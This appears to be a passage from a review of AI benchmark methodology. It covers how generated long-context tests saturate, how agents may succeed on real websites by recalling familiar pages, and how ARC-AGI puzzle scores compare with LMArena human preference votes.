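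Generated tests can also stop being informative once models do well on them. *CoPE* (2026) compared methods for helping language models use long texts. Every method scored almost perfectly on several generated tests that involved finding a fact hidden in a long text, although the methods differed considerably on real tasks. The negative correlation for network problems may have a related cause. Models that train on generated problems can improve on them in ways that don't help elsewhere, which makes their scores weaker evidence of other abilities.

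Success on the real task, which all these comparisons take as the standard, can also mislead. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) points out that models have usually seen real websites and file managers during training. A model that completes a purchase may be recalling a familiar page, while in an invented environment it has to work out what the buttons do. For a claim about reasoning rather than usefulness, the invented environment can be the better test.

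There is no real task that everyone accepts as the standard for reasoning. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It finds that people do not necessarily prefer the models that do better on the puzzles, and concludes that such puzzles are a poor guide to general competence. This is a fair criticism of using them to choose a chatbot, but people also vote for a pleasant tone or a clear layout, so a model can lose votes without reasoning any worse.
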